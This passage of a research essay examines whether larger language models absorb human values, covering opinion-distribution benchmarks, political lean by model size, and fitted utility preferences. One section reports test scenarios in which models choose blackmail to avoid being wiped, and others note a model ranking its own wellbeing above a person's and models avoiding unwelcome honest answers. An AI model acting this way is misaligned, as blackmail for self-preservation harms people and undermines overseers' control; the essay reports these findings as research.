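| 75 to 25 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 60 to 40 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

On questions that split people 90 to 10, the model beats a uniform guess on average if it picks the majority's side more than half the time. At 75 to 25, it has to pick that side more than 70% of the time. At 60 to 40, it does worse than the uniform guess even if it always picks the majority's side. A small model that often commits to the wrong side would therefore do worse after post-training, while a large one would improve on questions where people broadly agree. This fits how *SimBench* scores change with model size.

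Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) provide separate evidence in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* that larger models side with the majority more often. They wrote 2,262 requests for advice, each with two opposing courses of action, and had ten people choose between them. In one request, a flash sale on a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

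When eight of ten people agreed, models with fewer than 25 billion parameters often did little better than chance at matching the majority. The larger and proprietary models matched it in up to about 85% of cases. But when people split evenly, models of every size still tended to repeat themselves. When a model answered the same request 20 times, more than 91% of its answers, on average, recommended the same action.

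The prompt required models to commit to one action, so they couldn't hedge, but they could still choose different actions on different runs. Consistency may also be desirable in an adviser. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't argue that an assistant should draw its advice at random from the population's preferences, and they leave open what it should do when people disagree.

### Two kinds of models, two kinds of questions

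*SimBench* compares base and post-trained models using a different task for each. The researchers read the base models' distributions from the probabilities of the option letters, which is close to emulation, but asked the post-trained models to state percentages, which is estimation. This was reasonable because every post-trained model they checked did worse with letter probabilities, and many then scored far below zero. Their method gives each type of model its better format, but it mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of changing the task.

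Grief-Albert and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much this matters. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, the error was 0.274 when the base version emulated people, 0.223 when it estimated the shares, and 0.185 when the post-trained version estimated them. Changing the task accounts for 0.051 of the 0.089 improvement, and post-training for the other 0.038. In the Qwen3 pair, the change of task also accounts for just over half of the improvement. In these experiments, emulation used free answers instead of option letters, so the split could be different in *SimBench*.

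The steep rise among post-trained models is therefore a rise in how well they estimate the spread of opinions. It is not evidence that larger assistants give more representative answers when they speak for themselves or play a respondent.

The different formats also affect the researchers' explanation of the trade-off. They used a statistical model to divide post-training's average benefit of 4.72 points into two parts:

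- a gain of 6.46 points that did not depend on the entropy of the model's distribution, which they attribute to better instruction-following
- a loss of 1.74 points because post-training lowered that entropy

The gain also includes whatever the models gained from stating percentages. Post-training probably narrows actual answers by more than the measured loss, because stated percentages are much flatter than letter probabilities. The letter probabilities in *Speak vs. Know* were much more concentrated than people's answers, but Liu and colleagues found that the same models' stated percentages were slightly flatter than people's answers, with an average entropy of 0.83 to 0.87.

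Comparing models within post-training is cleaner because they all stated percentages. OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters scored −20.5 after supervised fine-tuning and 9.4 after preference tuning. The 32-billion model rose from 11.3 to 19.8, but the 7-billion model fell from −11.4 to −19.6. Preference tuning improved estimation in the two larger models, even though it tends to narrow a model's answers.

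### Whether stronger models close the gap

If estimation and emulation improved together, the difference between them would matter less as models grew. Meister and colleagues measured this difference as the percentage by which a model's error increases when it writes 30 answers instead of stating the shares:

gap = error of the 30 answers / error of the stated shares − 1

| Model | Error, stated shares | Error, 30 answers | Gap |
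|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 21% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | 44% |

The gap was larger in the more capable model of each pair. This is partly because 30 answers have a chance error that better knowledge doesn't reduce. But Opus's 30 answers also had a higher error than Haiku's, although Opus stated the shares more accurately.

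The option a model gives the highest percentage can also differ from the answer it would choose itself, even when the prompt names a country. When Liu and colleagues asked their three models to answer as a typical person from a given country, the option with the highest stated percentage differed from the most probable answer letter on 37% of questions. Overall, the options with the highest stated percentages were no closer to people's most common answers than the most probable letters were. The stated percentages did better almost entirely because of their spread.

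Scores for newer models come from other tests and can't be compared directly with those in *SimBench*. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on economic games and personality questionnaires. The six general-purpose models among its top performers reproduced only 53 to 70% of the standard deviation of people's responses.

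The task itself may explain part of this narrowness. In most of these tests, models had to predict a particular person's response from information about that person. The variance of people's responses has two parts:

total variance = variance of the best guesses + average variance around them

A model that gives its best guess for each person reproduces only the variation in opinion that its information about people explains. If that information explains 36% of the variance, the best possible guesses would have √0.36 = 60% of the human standard deviation. They would predict individuals well but understate how much opinions vary across the population.

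By contrast, Centaur, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked second of 20 models at matching distributions but 18th at predicting individuals. It reproduced 93% of the human standard deviation. When the models had only a person's demographic traits, Centaur's distribution of questionnaire answers had a Wasserstein distance of 0.43 from the real one, compared with 0.73 for Claude Opus 5 and 1.14 for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. Resampling the human answers gave a distance of 0.26. Claude Opus 5 did much better than the small Qwen3 model, but the right training data improved the match more than general ability did.

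More capable models aren't always better at imitating people. *SP-ABCBench*, a set of 30 tests in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), compares models with people's views and habits in computer security. OpenAI's smallest models averaged 60.3 points and its larger ones 56.5. The paper attributes this to people often making careless security decisions, which a more capable model may be worse at imitating. More reasoning didn't improve GPT-5's results either.

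### One character or less variety

Grief-Albert and colleagues discuss two possible reasons why post-training narrows the range of answers a model gives when emulating people. One is that it replaces the many characters a base model can play with a single helpful assistant. When asked to answer as a Protestant, the model would then give an assistant's portrayal of one. In the mixture formula, post-training would move nearly all the weight p(a|x) onto one author. This would also explain why the model can still estimate how opinions are spread, since a helpful assistant asked for a statistic would try to give the right one.

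The simpler explanation is that post-training reduces entropy in general, making likely answers more likely whoever is supposed to be speaking. The doubled differences between groups don't show which explanation is right, because this effect alone can produce them.

If sharpening is the only problem, raising the temperature should fix it. Grief-Albert and colleagues sampled the post-trained models at a temperature of 1.5, and the answers were still 8 to 14 times as similar to one another in their word pairs as the base models' answers. This is a weak test, because a temperature of 1.5 only lowers 1,000-to-1 odds to 100 to 1. Meister and colleagues halved the error of GPT-4's letter probabilities, to 0.273, by adjusting the temperature, which suggests that much of its problem was excessive certainty. The error for Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters fell only from 0.495 to 0.469, but their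 adjustment can't have been the best one for Llama, because a very high temperature would have produced a uniform guess, with an error of 0.363.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, searched for the best temperature for a post-trained Llama model with 1 billion parameters, using Pew questions. A single temperature for all questions reduced the average Wasserstein distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Using the real answers to choose the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. Half the error remained even then, because changing the temperature never changes which option is most probable. Fine-tuning on other Pew questions reduced the distance to 0.13 without access to the answers to the test questions. Much of this model's error came from too little entropy, but it had also learned some of the wrong preferences.

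The subjects on which models fail give some support to the assistant explanation. In *SimBench*, even the best models often did worse than a uniform guess on questionnaires about manipulating others and on belief in conspiracy theories, where an agreeable assistant's answers would differ most from many people's. If models lost entropy equally on every subject, they wouldn't do especially badly on these. However, the models were stating percentages, which a helpful assistant should do well, so playing one character can't fully explain the failure.

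Comparing each assistant with its own base model would be a better test. If post-training only sharpens the distribution of answers, the two models should rank the options in the same order for every group, and a higher temperature should recover most of the lost spread. If the assistant character is responsible for the loss, the order should shift toward that character's views, whichever group the prompt names. Grief-Albert and colleagues also propose finding the training stage at which the variety disappears and checking whether answers for different groups depend on the same internal representations.

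## Why larger models take firmer stances and agree more with one another

Several studies report that larger assistants lean further left on political questions and that capable models' preferences resemble one another. But a model can score further left just because it contradicts itself less, and models can grow alike for reasons that have little to do with the people who wrote their training text. These findings are therefore not enough to show that models converge toward those people's views.

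### Larger models and German parties

Before the 2024 European elections, *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) tested five open assistants on the Wahl-O-Mat, an official German voting-advice quiz. Users agree, disagree or stay neutral on 38 statements (for example, that the EU should be allowed to levy its own taxes), and the quiz compares their answers with the parties' positions. In German, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters matched the Greens at 88.2% and the far-right AfD at 21.1%, while the version with 8 billion parameters matched the AfD at 30.3%. In English, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was neutral so often that the quiz could not match it to any party.

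Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, repeated the exercise with seven models and the quiz for Germany's 2025 federal election. They scored the match between a model and a party as

alignment = (1/N) Σ [1 − ½ |A(s) − B(s)|]

where A(s) and B(s) are the party's and the model's answers to statement s, with 0 for yes, 1 for neutral and 2 for no. The same answer earns 1 point, the opposite answer 0, and a neutral reply to a party that took a side 0.5. The researchers then gave each of five parties seats in an imaginary parliament according to its alignment with the model. They placed the parties at equal intervals from −1 (the Left) to 1 (the AfD) and took the average position of the seats as the model's lean. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion 14%, and the largest 22%.

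Only the two pairs of Llama models in this comparison differ mainly in size, because the two 32-billion-parameter models, DeepSeek R1 and S1, are reasoning models from other developers. Model generation also had an effect, though a smaller one, as Llama 3 models leaned about 3 points further left than Llama 2 models of similar size. Meta may also have post-trained its large and small models differently.

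### Fourteen languages

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) compared different sizes of Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 (8, 14 and 32 billion) and Aya Expanse (8 and 32 billion). Each model took the Political Compass Test in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the instructions. The test is an online questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

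In all three families, the larger models' answers were more left-wing and libertarian. The smaller Aya model's answers were scattered across the political compass depending on the language, while the larger model's clustered tightly in the libertarian left for nearly all languages. But in some families, answers in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian stayed near the centre or moved the other way.

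Larger models also showed more statistically significant differences between languages. Of the 91 possible language pairs, 28 differed significantly on the social axis for the smaller Aya model and 53 for the larger one. The count for Qwen3 rose from 16 at 8 billion parameters to 43 at 32 billion. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models develop finer-grained political representations. But a gap of the same size is also more likely to be significant when a model answers more consistently within each language.

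### Four explanations

At least four explanations could account for a lean that grows with size. More than one may be right, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What changes with size | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Closer fit to left-leaning text | The model reproduces the text's political balance more exactly | Base models show the trend too, and training on right-leaning text reverses it |
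| Firmer answers | The model contradicts itself less | The lean among consistent answers stays the same, and right-wing positions also become firmer |
| Preference training | Post-training has a stronger effect | The lean grows in post-trained models but not in their base models |
| Factual accuracy | The model knows more | The lean grows on factual questions that divide the parties, but not on questions of value |

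Firmer answers alone could produce the whole trend. A model's lean can be measured as its share of left-wing answers minus its share of right-wing ones. Suppose a small and a large model both have a lean of 0.6 on the questions they answer consistently, with 80% of those answers left-wing and 20% right-wing. Their other answers depend on the wording or the order of the options, and split evenly between left and right. If the small model answers consistently 20% of the time, its measured lean is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. If the large model does so 80% of the time, its measured lean is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which is four times as large even though the two models hold the same views.

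Neutral answers have a similar effect on the German score. Suppose a model always takes a side and its alignment with the five parties, from left to right, is 80, 75, 75, 45 and 25%. Its lean is 23% to the left. If it has the same views but answers "neutral" to a random three quarters of the statements, every alignment moves toward 50% and the lean falls to 7%. This drop is slightly larger than the difference in lean Exler and colleagues found between their largest and smallest models.

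### Evidence that larger models answer more firmly

Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, measured consistency directly, using the same 239 voting-advice statements as the study of Olmo 3's training text. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt. They counted a model's stance on a statement as reliable only if it was statistically clear, stayed the same when they paraphrased the statement or swapped the answer labels, and flipped when they negated or reversed the statement. Among six assistants with 7 to 70 billion parameters, larger models gave reliable answers to more statements.

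The larger models took left-wing positions on the environment, welfare and social issues, but they also supported right-wing law-and-order policies and had no consistent preference on migration or foreign policy. This fits the idea that size makes existing positions firmer, whether left-wing or right-wing. But larger models agreed more with left-wing parties even on reliable statements, so firmness may not fully explain the results. This comparison is imperfect because each model has its own set of reliable statements, and a small model's set may contain mostly easy ones.

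The 2024 Wahl-O-Mat results offer a rough test of how much small and large models differ when their answers always take a side. In English, neither Llama 3 model ever answered "neutral". The small and large versions matched the libertarian Pirate Party almost equally well, at 84.2% and 85.5%, while their matches with the progressive party Volt were 81.6% and 90.8%. The difference between the models was therefore modest, at least for these two parties. But the researchers tested only one wording of each statement per language, and an answer that takes a side can still change with the wording.

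How often a model stays neutral also depends heavily on the test. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters was too neutral in English to be scored in 2024, but with the 2025 statements and prompt it leaned 6.8 points further left in English than in German. Exler and colleagues found that models generally chose "neutral" more often in German and leaned slightly less on average, at 13.5% compared with 15.0% in English. They interpret this as a political preference that depends on the language, but the extra neutral answers could also produce the smaller average.

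*Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages* (2025) also found that larger models were more consistent but not more neutral. GPT-4 kept a fairly stable position on the political compass across languages, while GPT-3.5 moved between quadrants. These two models differ in much more than size, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Text or preference training

Ceron and colleagues found 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in Olmo 3's main pretraining text. A model that reproduced this balance would have a lean of (1.77 − 1) / (1.77 + 1) = 0.28. A stronger lean would need a cause other than the text, unless political questionnaires resemble a part of the text that leans further left than the rest.

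The text's influence should be easiest to see in base models. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) collected 88,110 answers from 11 models to 89 political statements, using 30 combinations of wording and instructions. Base models scored near zero on average, while their post-trained versions leaned left in all three open families. Size made little difference among the open post-trained models. Llama with 13 billion parameters and Falcon with 40 billion scored close to their 7-billion-parameter counterparts.

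This makes preference training, or post-training more generally, a more likely source of the lean. It also weakens the claim that the lean always grows with size, although the larger Llama model in the comparison is less than twice the size of the smaller one. But a score near zero may mean that a model answers inconsistently rather than that it is neutral, as with the base models Rozado tested. The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored moderately left when the prompt asked for its opinion and strongly right when the prompt told it to "please respond".

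*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues that alignment training favours left-wing positions because its aims overlap more with the moral concerns of the left than with those of the right. This might explain why post-trained models from different companies lean the same way. It could also explain a lean that grows with model size, but only if larger models learn those aims more thoroughly or apply them to more questions.

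### Truthfulness as a source of the lean

If one party's supporters are more often wrong about a factual matter, a model that learns the facts will disagree with them more. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested whether training for truthfulness alone produces a political lean. They trained reward models, based on Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, to score true statements above false ones. The training data came from four sources, including school-level science questions and facts from Wikipedia. Before training, they removed the political material they found, about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others.

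The researchers then scored 13,855 pairs of left- and right-wing statements on the same topics. In 11 of 12 combinations of model size and dataset, the left-wing statements received higher average rewards, and the gap usually grew with size. All Pythia models learned from the same pretraining text, so this is one of the few tests of size that holds it fixed. But size wasn't the only difference between the models, because training adjusted all the parameters of the smallest one and only a small added set in the other two. A larger reward model may also spread its scores more widely, which would increase the gap without a stronger preference.

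Fulay and colleagues checked whether wording could explain the lean, for instance if words such as "not" were more common in both false and right-wing statements. A simple model that used only short word sequences showed a similar lean on one dataset, which contained facts and falsehoods written by language models, but not on the other three. However, GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-wing ones more convincing.

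The researchers also analysed three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three favoured left-wing statements, and the larger ones did so more strongly, but the models also differed in training data and method. The following table shows the reward for right-wing statements minus the reward for left-wing ones on selected topics, calculated from the researchers' regression estimates. Negative numbers favour the left. The two columns use different reward scales, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

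| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The experiment shows that training on apparently neutral facts can shift political scores, but gives little support to the idea that models lean left because the left is correct about the facts. If accuracy caused the lean, it should be strong on climate change, where there is a scientific consensus, and weak on questions of value. But in the models trained on truthfulness, the lean was more than three times as large on labour unions as on climate change. These models also favoured right-wing statements on the death penalty, which is largely a moral question.

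### What the tests measure

Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the tests. Faulborn and colleagues point out that the Political Compass Test has little documentation of how its creators chose or tested the propositions, and that it includes loaded wording and irrelevant items, such as one about astrology. GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who refuse available work should not expect society's support. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that the government should do more to provide for everyone. The first answer counts as right-wing and the second as left-wing, but the model may just tend to agree with the statements it is given.

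To deal with this, Faulborn and colleagues included a reversed version of every statement. For each political side, they took the share of answers that agreed with its statements minus the share that disagreed. The bias is half the difference between the two sides' results, so a model that agrees with everything scores zero. GPT-3.5 showed a stronger lean on the Political Compass Test than on the World Values Survey, and the two tests ranked the 11 models in noticeably different orders.

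Voting-advice quizzes at least concern real policies, but they have no neutral centre. Exler and colleagues put the Greens at the centre because of where they sit in parliament, so agreeing with them doesn't count as leaning left. By the same measure, the newly elected German parliament was 37% to the right.

Other kinds of tests also find that recent assistants generally lean left. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) had models vote on motions that real parliaments had decided, and found left-leaning or centrist tendencies and a bias against right-wing conservative parties. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses multi-turn role-play, seven of eight models leaned significantly left. Grok leaned slightly right on average, but its scores varied too much for the result to be significant.

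Writing tasks can give different results from questionnaires. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) gave models equal numbers of left-wing, centrist and right-wing news articles to summarise. Between 44 and 54% of the output from small Qwen2.5 models leaned left, but 50 to 56% from Llama 3 models leaned right. The smallest Gemma 3 model was fairly balanced, and larger ones leaned more to the right. Larger models therefore do not consistently lean further left across both these summaries and the questionnaires.

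### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

In the most useful experiment, researchers would take base models of several sizes, all trained on the same text, and give them identical post-training. They would put each political statement to every model in many wordings, then report how often the model answers consistently and its lean when it does. They would compare the leans of small and large models only on statements that both answer consistently. If those leans are equal, the larger models' greater firmness explains the trend.

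If the lean still grows with model size in base models, that would suggest it comes from the pretraining text. Researchers could test this further by repeating the experiment with right-leaning pretraining text, in which case larger models should lean further right than smaller ones. If the lean grows with size only after post-training, they could replace the human preference data with data from raters of different political views, or with tasks that have no political content. To test the accuracy explanation, they would need to separate factual questions, such as whether human activity is warming the climate, from value questions, such as how much people should sacrifice to prevent it.

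### How researchers compare models' preferences

Models have preferences about much more than party politics. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied how 23 models chose among 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. Each prompt described two outcomes and asked the model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated each question with the outcomes in both orders and combined the answers into a probability of choosing each outcome.

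They then fitted utilities, numbers that describe how strongly the model favours each outcome. Their formula treats each utility as a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ converts its input into a probability using the standard bell curve. If one outcome's mean is 1 higher than the other's and both variances are 1, the model should choose the first outcome Φ(0.71) = 76% of the time. The better the fitted means and variances predict choices that the researchers left out of the fit, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

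Larger models' choices fitted the formula better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Two of the eight possible patterns of preference among three outcomes are cycles, so a model that chose at random would produce them 25% of the time. The largest models produced them less than 1% of the time.

The researchers compared models in pairs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two models' lists of utilities are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity rose with scores on the academic exam MMLU, a pattern the researchers call "utility convergence". They suspect that pretraining on overlapping data causes it. Because they ordered the models by exam score, the trend reflects newer data and better post-training as well as size.

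### Why agreement between models is not agreement with the authors

None of these comparisons includes people, so they can't show whether models are approaching the authors' preferences.

Firmer answers alone could raise the similarity. Random errors weaken the correlation between two sets of measurements:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁R₂)

where R₁ and R₂ are the shares of variance in each model's fitted utilities that would recur in a fresh test. Suppose the true correlation between any two models is 0.9. Two small models with R = 0.3 would have an observed correlation of 0.27, and two large ones with R = 0.9 would have one of 0.81. The models' preferences would seem to converge although only the noise had changed. Researchers could check for this by fitting each model's utilities twice, on separate halves of its choices, and correcting for the difference.

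If the models' preferences really are becoming more alike, shared influences other than the authors' views could explain it. The models learn from similar web text, and their developers use similar methods to make them helpful and harmless. Some also learn from other models' answers or judgments, as Olmo 3 did. A preference that begins as an accident in one popular model could spread this way even if no person holds it.

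The convergence isn't uniform. Christian and colleagues found that the contrast between Llama and Gemma assistants generally grew with model size. Shared influences may make models agree on most outcomes without removing the differences between model families.

Some of the fitted values are also ones that few authors would endorse. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number N of people who benefit from an outcome and fitted the curve

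U(N) = a ln N + b

separately for each group. They then calculated how many people from one group had the same utility as one person from another. By this method, GPT-4o treated about ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives as equal to one atheist life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny favouring one country's people over another's.

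These ratios look more extreme than the choices behind them because the logarithm turns a moderate preference into a large exchange rate. If a is 0.5 for both groups and their values of b differ by 1.15, the ratio is e^(1.15/0.5) = 10. But with variances of 1, the model would still save one person from the disfavoured group over one from the favoured group 21% of the time. Even so, a consistent preference for saving atheists over Christians is hard to attribute to the views of English-language writers, many of whom are Christian. It might come from how the groups appear in text, or from post-training that discourages favouring majorities, but the experiment can't distinguish these causes.

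### Do forced choices create preferences?

A critic could object that the models have no preferences between lives until they are made to choose. On this view, the prompt doesn't allow them to answer that two lives are worth the same, so any slight association with a word or an option's letter decides the answer, and the fitting procedure turns that answer into a utility.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that models can express indifference. When a model has no clear preference between two outcomes, it often picks the same letter whichever outcome is listed first. Averaging the two orders turns this into a 50–50 split, and utilities fitted to the averaged data predict other choices better. They also translated the questions into six other languages, changed the phrasing and the labels, and inserted the questions into long software tasks. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ranked the outcomes much the same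 way each time.

The choices stay the same under translation and contain few cycles. Random choices would not be this consistent, which answers the objection that the choices are arbitrary. This consistency doesn't show that they express anything deeper than a stable association. A model that ranked outcomes by how pleasant their descriptions sound would also be consistent, and it would still have to choose between two lives it had no reason to rank. Letting the model call the outcomes equal would test the objection more directly than averaging does.

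Stable utilities should also predict behaviour outside the questionnaire, and Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that they do. When they asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found that offering models higher-utility outcomes as incentives for good work did not reliably improve their work. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of results without knowing which incentive a model had received. The utilities in each pair differed by 2.18 on average, so similarity between the incentives doesn't explain the result. The models may have done their best either way, or not believed that the outcome would follow.

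### Choices that models have to act on

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, addressed part of the objection by making 20 models carry out the task they chose. In one experiment, models picked which of two questions to answer, mostly real ones from Quora. In another, they picked between professional tasks from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic work assignments, and started on their choice.

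More capable models again had stronger and more coherent preferences. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of preference cycles (such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) was −0.67. It weakened only to −0.60 when the researchers excluded models with a strong bias toward the first or second option. On the professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of −0.25, which was not significant, so the apparent trend there may come from weak models that often chose by position.

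The models agreed on which types of question they preferred, with a median rank correlation of 0.79. They favoured explaining concepts and avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. Agreement on professional tasks was lower, at about 0.5 to 0.6, and some pairs of models showed almost none. Weaker models tended to agree with each other, as did stronger models. This supports Mazeika and colleagues' finding for capable models, but also suggests that weaker models share different preferences, rather than just noisier versions of the stronger models' preferences.

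Agreement also depended on what the models were doing. When they could write about anything, 84% of their 400 essays were contemplative, with memory and attention among the most common themes. When they had web search and other tools, they chose different activities from one another. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 made mathematical visualisations, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

Several of the shared preferences don't look like those of writers or raters. Given a choice between a question that someone had really asked and one designed to elicit the kind of essay models write when left alone, models nearly always chose the second. They also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such a question would lose to an otherwise similar one about 86% of the time, although developers train models to be honest and helpful. Wang and colleagues had no base models or human participants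 to compare, so they could not trace these preferences to pretraining or measure how far they differ from people's. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang et al., 2026), which they cite, found that models' stated values agreed almost perfectly with one another, far more than people's values do. Models would not agree so closely if, as a group, they reproduced the variety of views among the people who wrote their training text.

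## What this implies for whose values a model is given

If larger models came to share people's values just by getting better at predicting text, developers would only have to keep building larger ones. The argument that scale alone will align models with humanity needs three premises:

1. Larger models absorb human views more fully than smaller ones.
2. The views a model absorbs guide what it does.
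3. Human views are what a model ought to follow.

Whether the first premise is true depends on what "absorb" means. A model can know a value, express it or act on it, just as a person can know that a religion forbids alcohol without calling drinking wrong or giving it up. Larger models usually know more about people's values: they predict the answers of named groups better, though unequally across populations, and state more accurately how opinions split. But the values they express by default don't reliably move toward the public's as models get larger. Neither result shows how a model will act.

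### Knowing that blackmail is wrong

Anthropic tests models' actions with fictional dilemmas. In one, a model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reproduces reasoning typical of models that choose blackmail. The model acknowledges that using the affair could count as blackmail, calls this an ethical grey area and goes ahead because the stakes are high. It had evidently learned what people think of blackmail, so knowing more about human opinion might not have changed its decision.

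Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehavior to a gap in training. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of conversations with a user, in which the model had no tools and took no actions. They think that in the unfamiliar setting, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what AIs in such stories usually do. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, although it also misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude.

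If they are right, pretraining text did guide the model's behaviour, as the second premise requires, but that text was fiction about machines, not people's opinions about right and wrong. A larger model might imitate that fiction more convincingly. Reinforcement learning weakens the premise further, because rewards for completing tasks can favour behaviour that nobody described or endorsed in writing.

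### Which people should decide

The third premise leaves open which humans a model should follow. Santurkar and colleagues point out that no model can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion, and that matching a group is undesirable if its views are racist. Someone's judgment has to prevail, and there are at least five candidates.

The people who wrote the training text have the broadest claim to shape a model's values. Their writing covers subjects no pollster asks about, gives reasons as well as conclusions, and preserves the arguments of dissenters. No company or government commissioned most of it. But they never agreed to set a model's values, and those who wrote the most have the most influence. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) distinguishes inclusion from participation, since a person's words can be in the training data without that person having any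 say in what the model becomes.

Annotators influence a model's values by judging actual answers instead of abstract principles. This is valuable because people often can't specify good behaviour in advance but recognise it when they see it. However, there are few annotators, they follow the developer's instructions, and the usual training makes the model almost always give the answer that a modest majority of them preferred.

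On democratic grounds, a representative public has a better claim to choose a model's values than the people who write online or rate answers, since AI also affects people who do neither. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair instead of trying to identify the one true morality. People who lose a fair vote may still accept the result. The main difficulty is that somebody must first decide which public to ask, and a national sample has no obvious authority over users elsewhere. Respondents may also have thought little about how an AI should behave, and a majority can vote for rules that burden a minority.

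Users know their own circumstances and have to live with the results of the advice they get. Someone planning a religious funeral shouldn't need the approval of a national majority to get help with it. This argument fails when the help would harm others, as with a request to help make a bomb. Santurkar and colleagues also warn that adapting models to their users' views could deepen polarisation and create echo chambers.

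The remaining candidates are developers. Courts and regulators can hold a company responsible for its model, which they can't do with millions of anonymous writers. A company can also see risks that no single conversation reveals, such as mass political persuasion, and correct an error for everyone at once. The best argument against developers is that this power lets a small staff set the defaults for people in many countries who can't vote them out. OpenAI itself accepts in *Collective alignment* (2025), its account of a public consultation, that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone.

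Users, developers and the public have their strongest claims over different matters. It is reasonable for users to choose the tone and perspective they want, for developers to block help with weapons, and for the public to influence the defaults everyone shares. Referring only to "human views" gives no basis for dividing authority this way.

### People the text leaves out

People who write little have little influence on a model that learns from text. In a Stanford policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues report that models poorly reflected the views of older people, widowed people and regular churchgoers. Prompting the models to answer as members of such groups improved the results only modestly. The scores partly reflect how much each group's members agree with one another, but even with a better measure, people who write little would still have little influence.

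Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, suggest pretraining on more text from the population a model should represent. That can't help people who have written almost nothing, and what outsiders write about them is a poor substitute for their own writing. Researchers could ask them directly, but consultations tend to miss them too. Huang and colleagues excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because including them in pilots had produced poor data, and OpenAI's consultation required participants to read English. An update on OpenAI's grant programme for democratic input to AI reports that the digital divide can skew results.

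### Views that change and majorities that are wrong

Training text is written over decades, and opinions change in that time. If support for a policy rises steadily from 30% to 70% over 20 years, and people write the same amount about it every year, the text averages 50% support, 20 points below the current figure. A good model could use the dates of documents to infer the trend, but it can't detect a change that came after its last document.

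Many teams in OpenAI's grant programme found that public opinion changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. A model that followed every change in frequent polls would be unpredictable. The programme's update therefore recommends consultations thorough enough to find people's more lasting values, and sensitive or frequent enough to catch meaningful changes.

Current majority opinion can also be wrong. A model that perfectly matched the published opinion of the American South in 1850 would have defended slavery. The best case for learning values from text is probably that abolitionists were publishing too, and that a capable model could recognise the better argument. But this means abandoning the third premise as it stands, because a model that follows the better argument is no longer following the prevailing view. A close match with people's opinions would then not be evidence of success.

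Another possible standard is what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which AI researchers call "coherent extrapolated volition". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger considers the choice between Claude 3 Opus and a median human by this standard "a pretty close call", and would probably choose Claude, but is still very worried about future models. Nobody can poll people on what they would think after ideal reflection, so there is no practical way to test whether larger models are converging on those views.

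### Three ways to represent disagreement

A developer doesn't have to choose one view for every answer. Sorensen and colleagues define three ways in which a model can be pluralistic:

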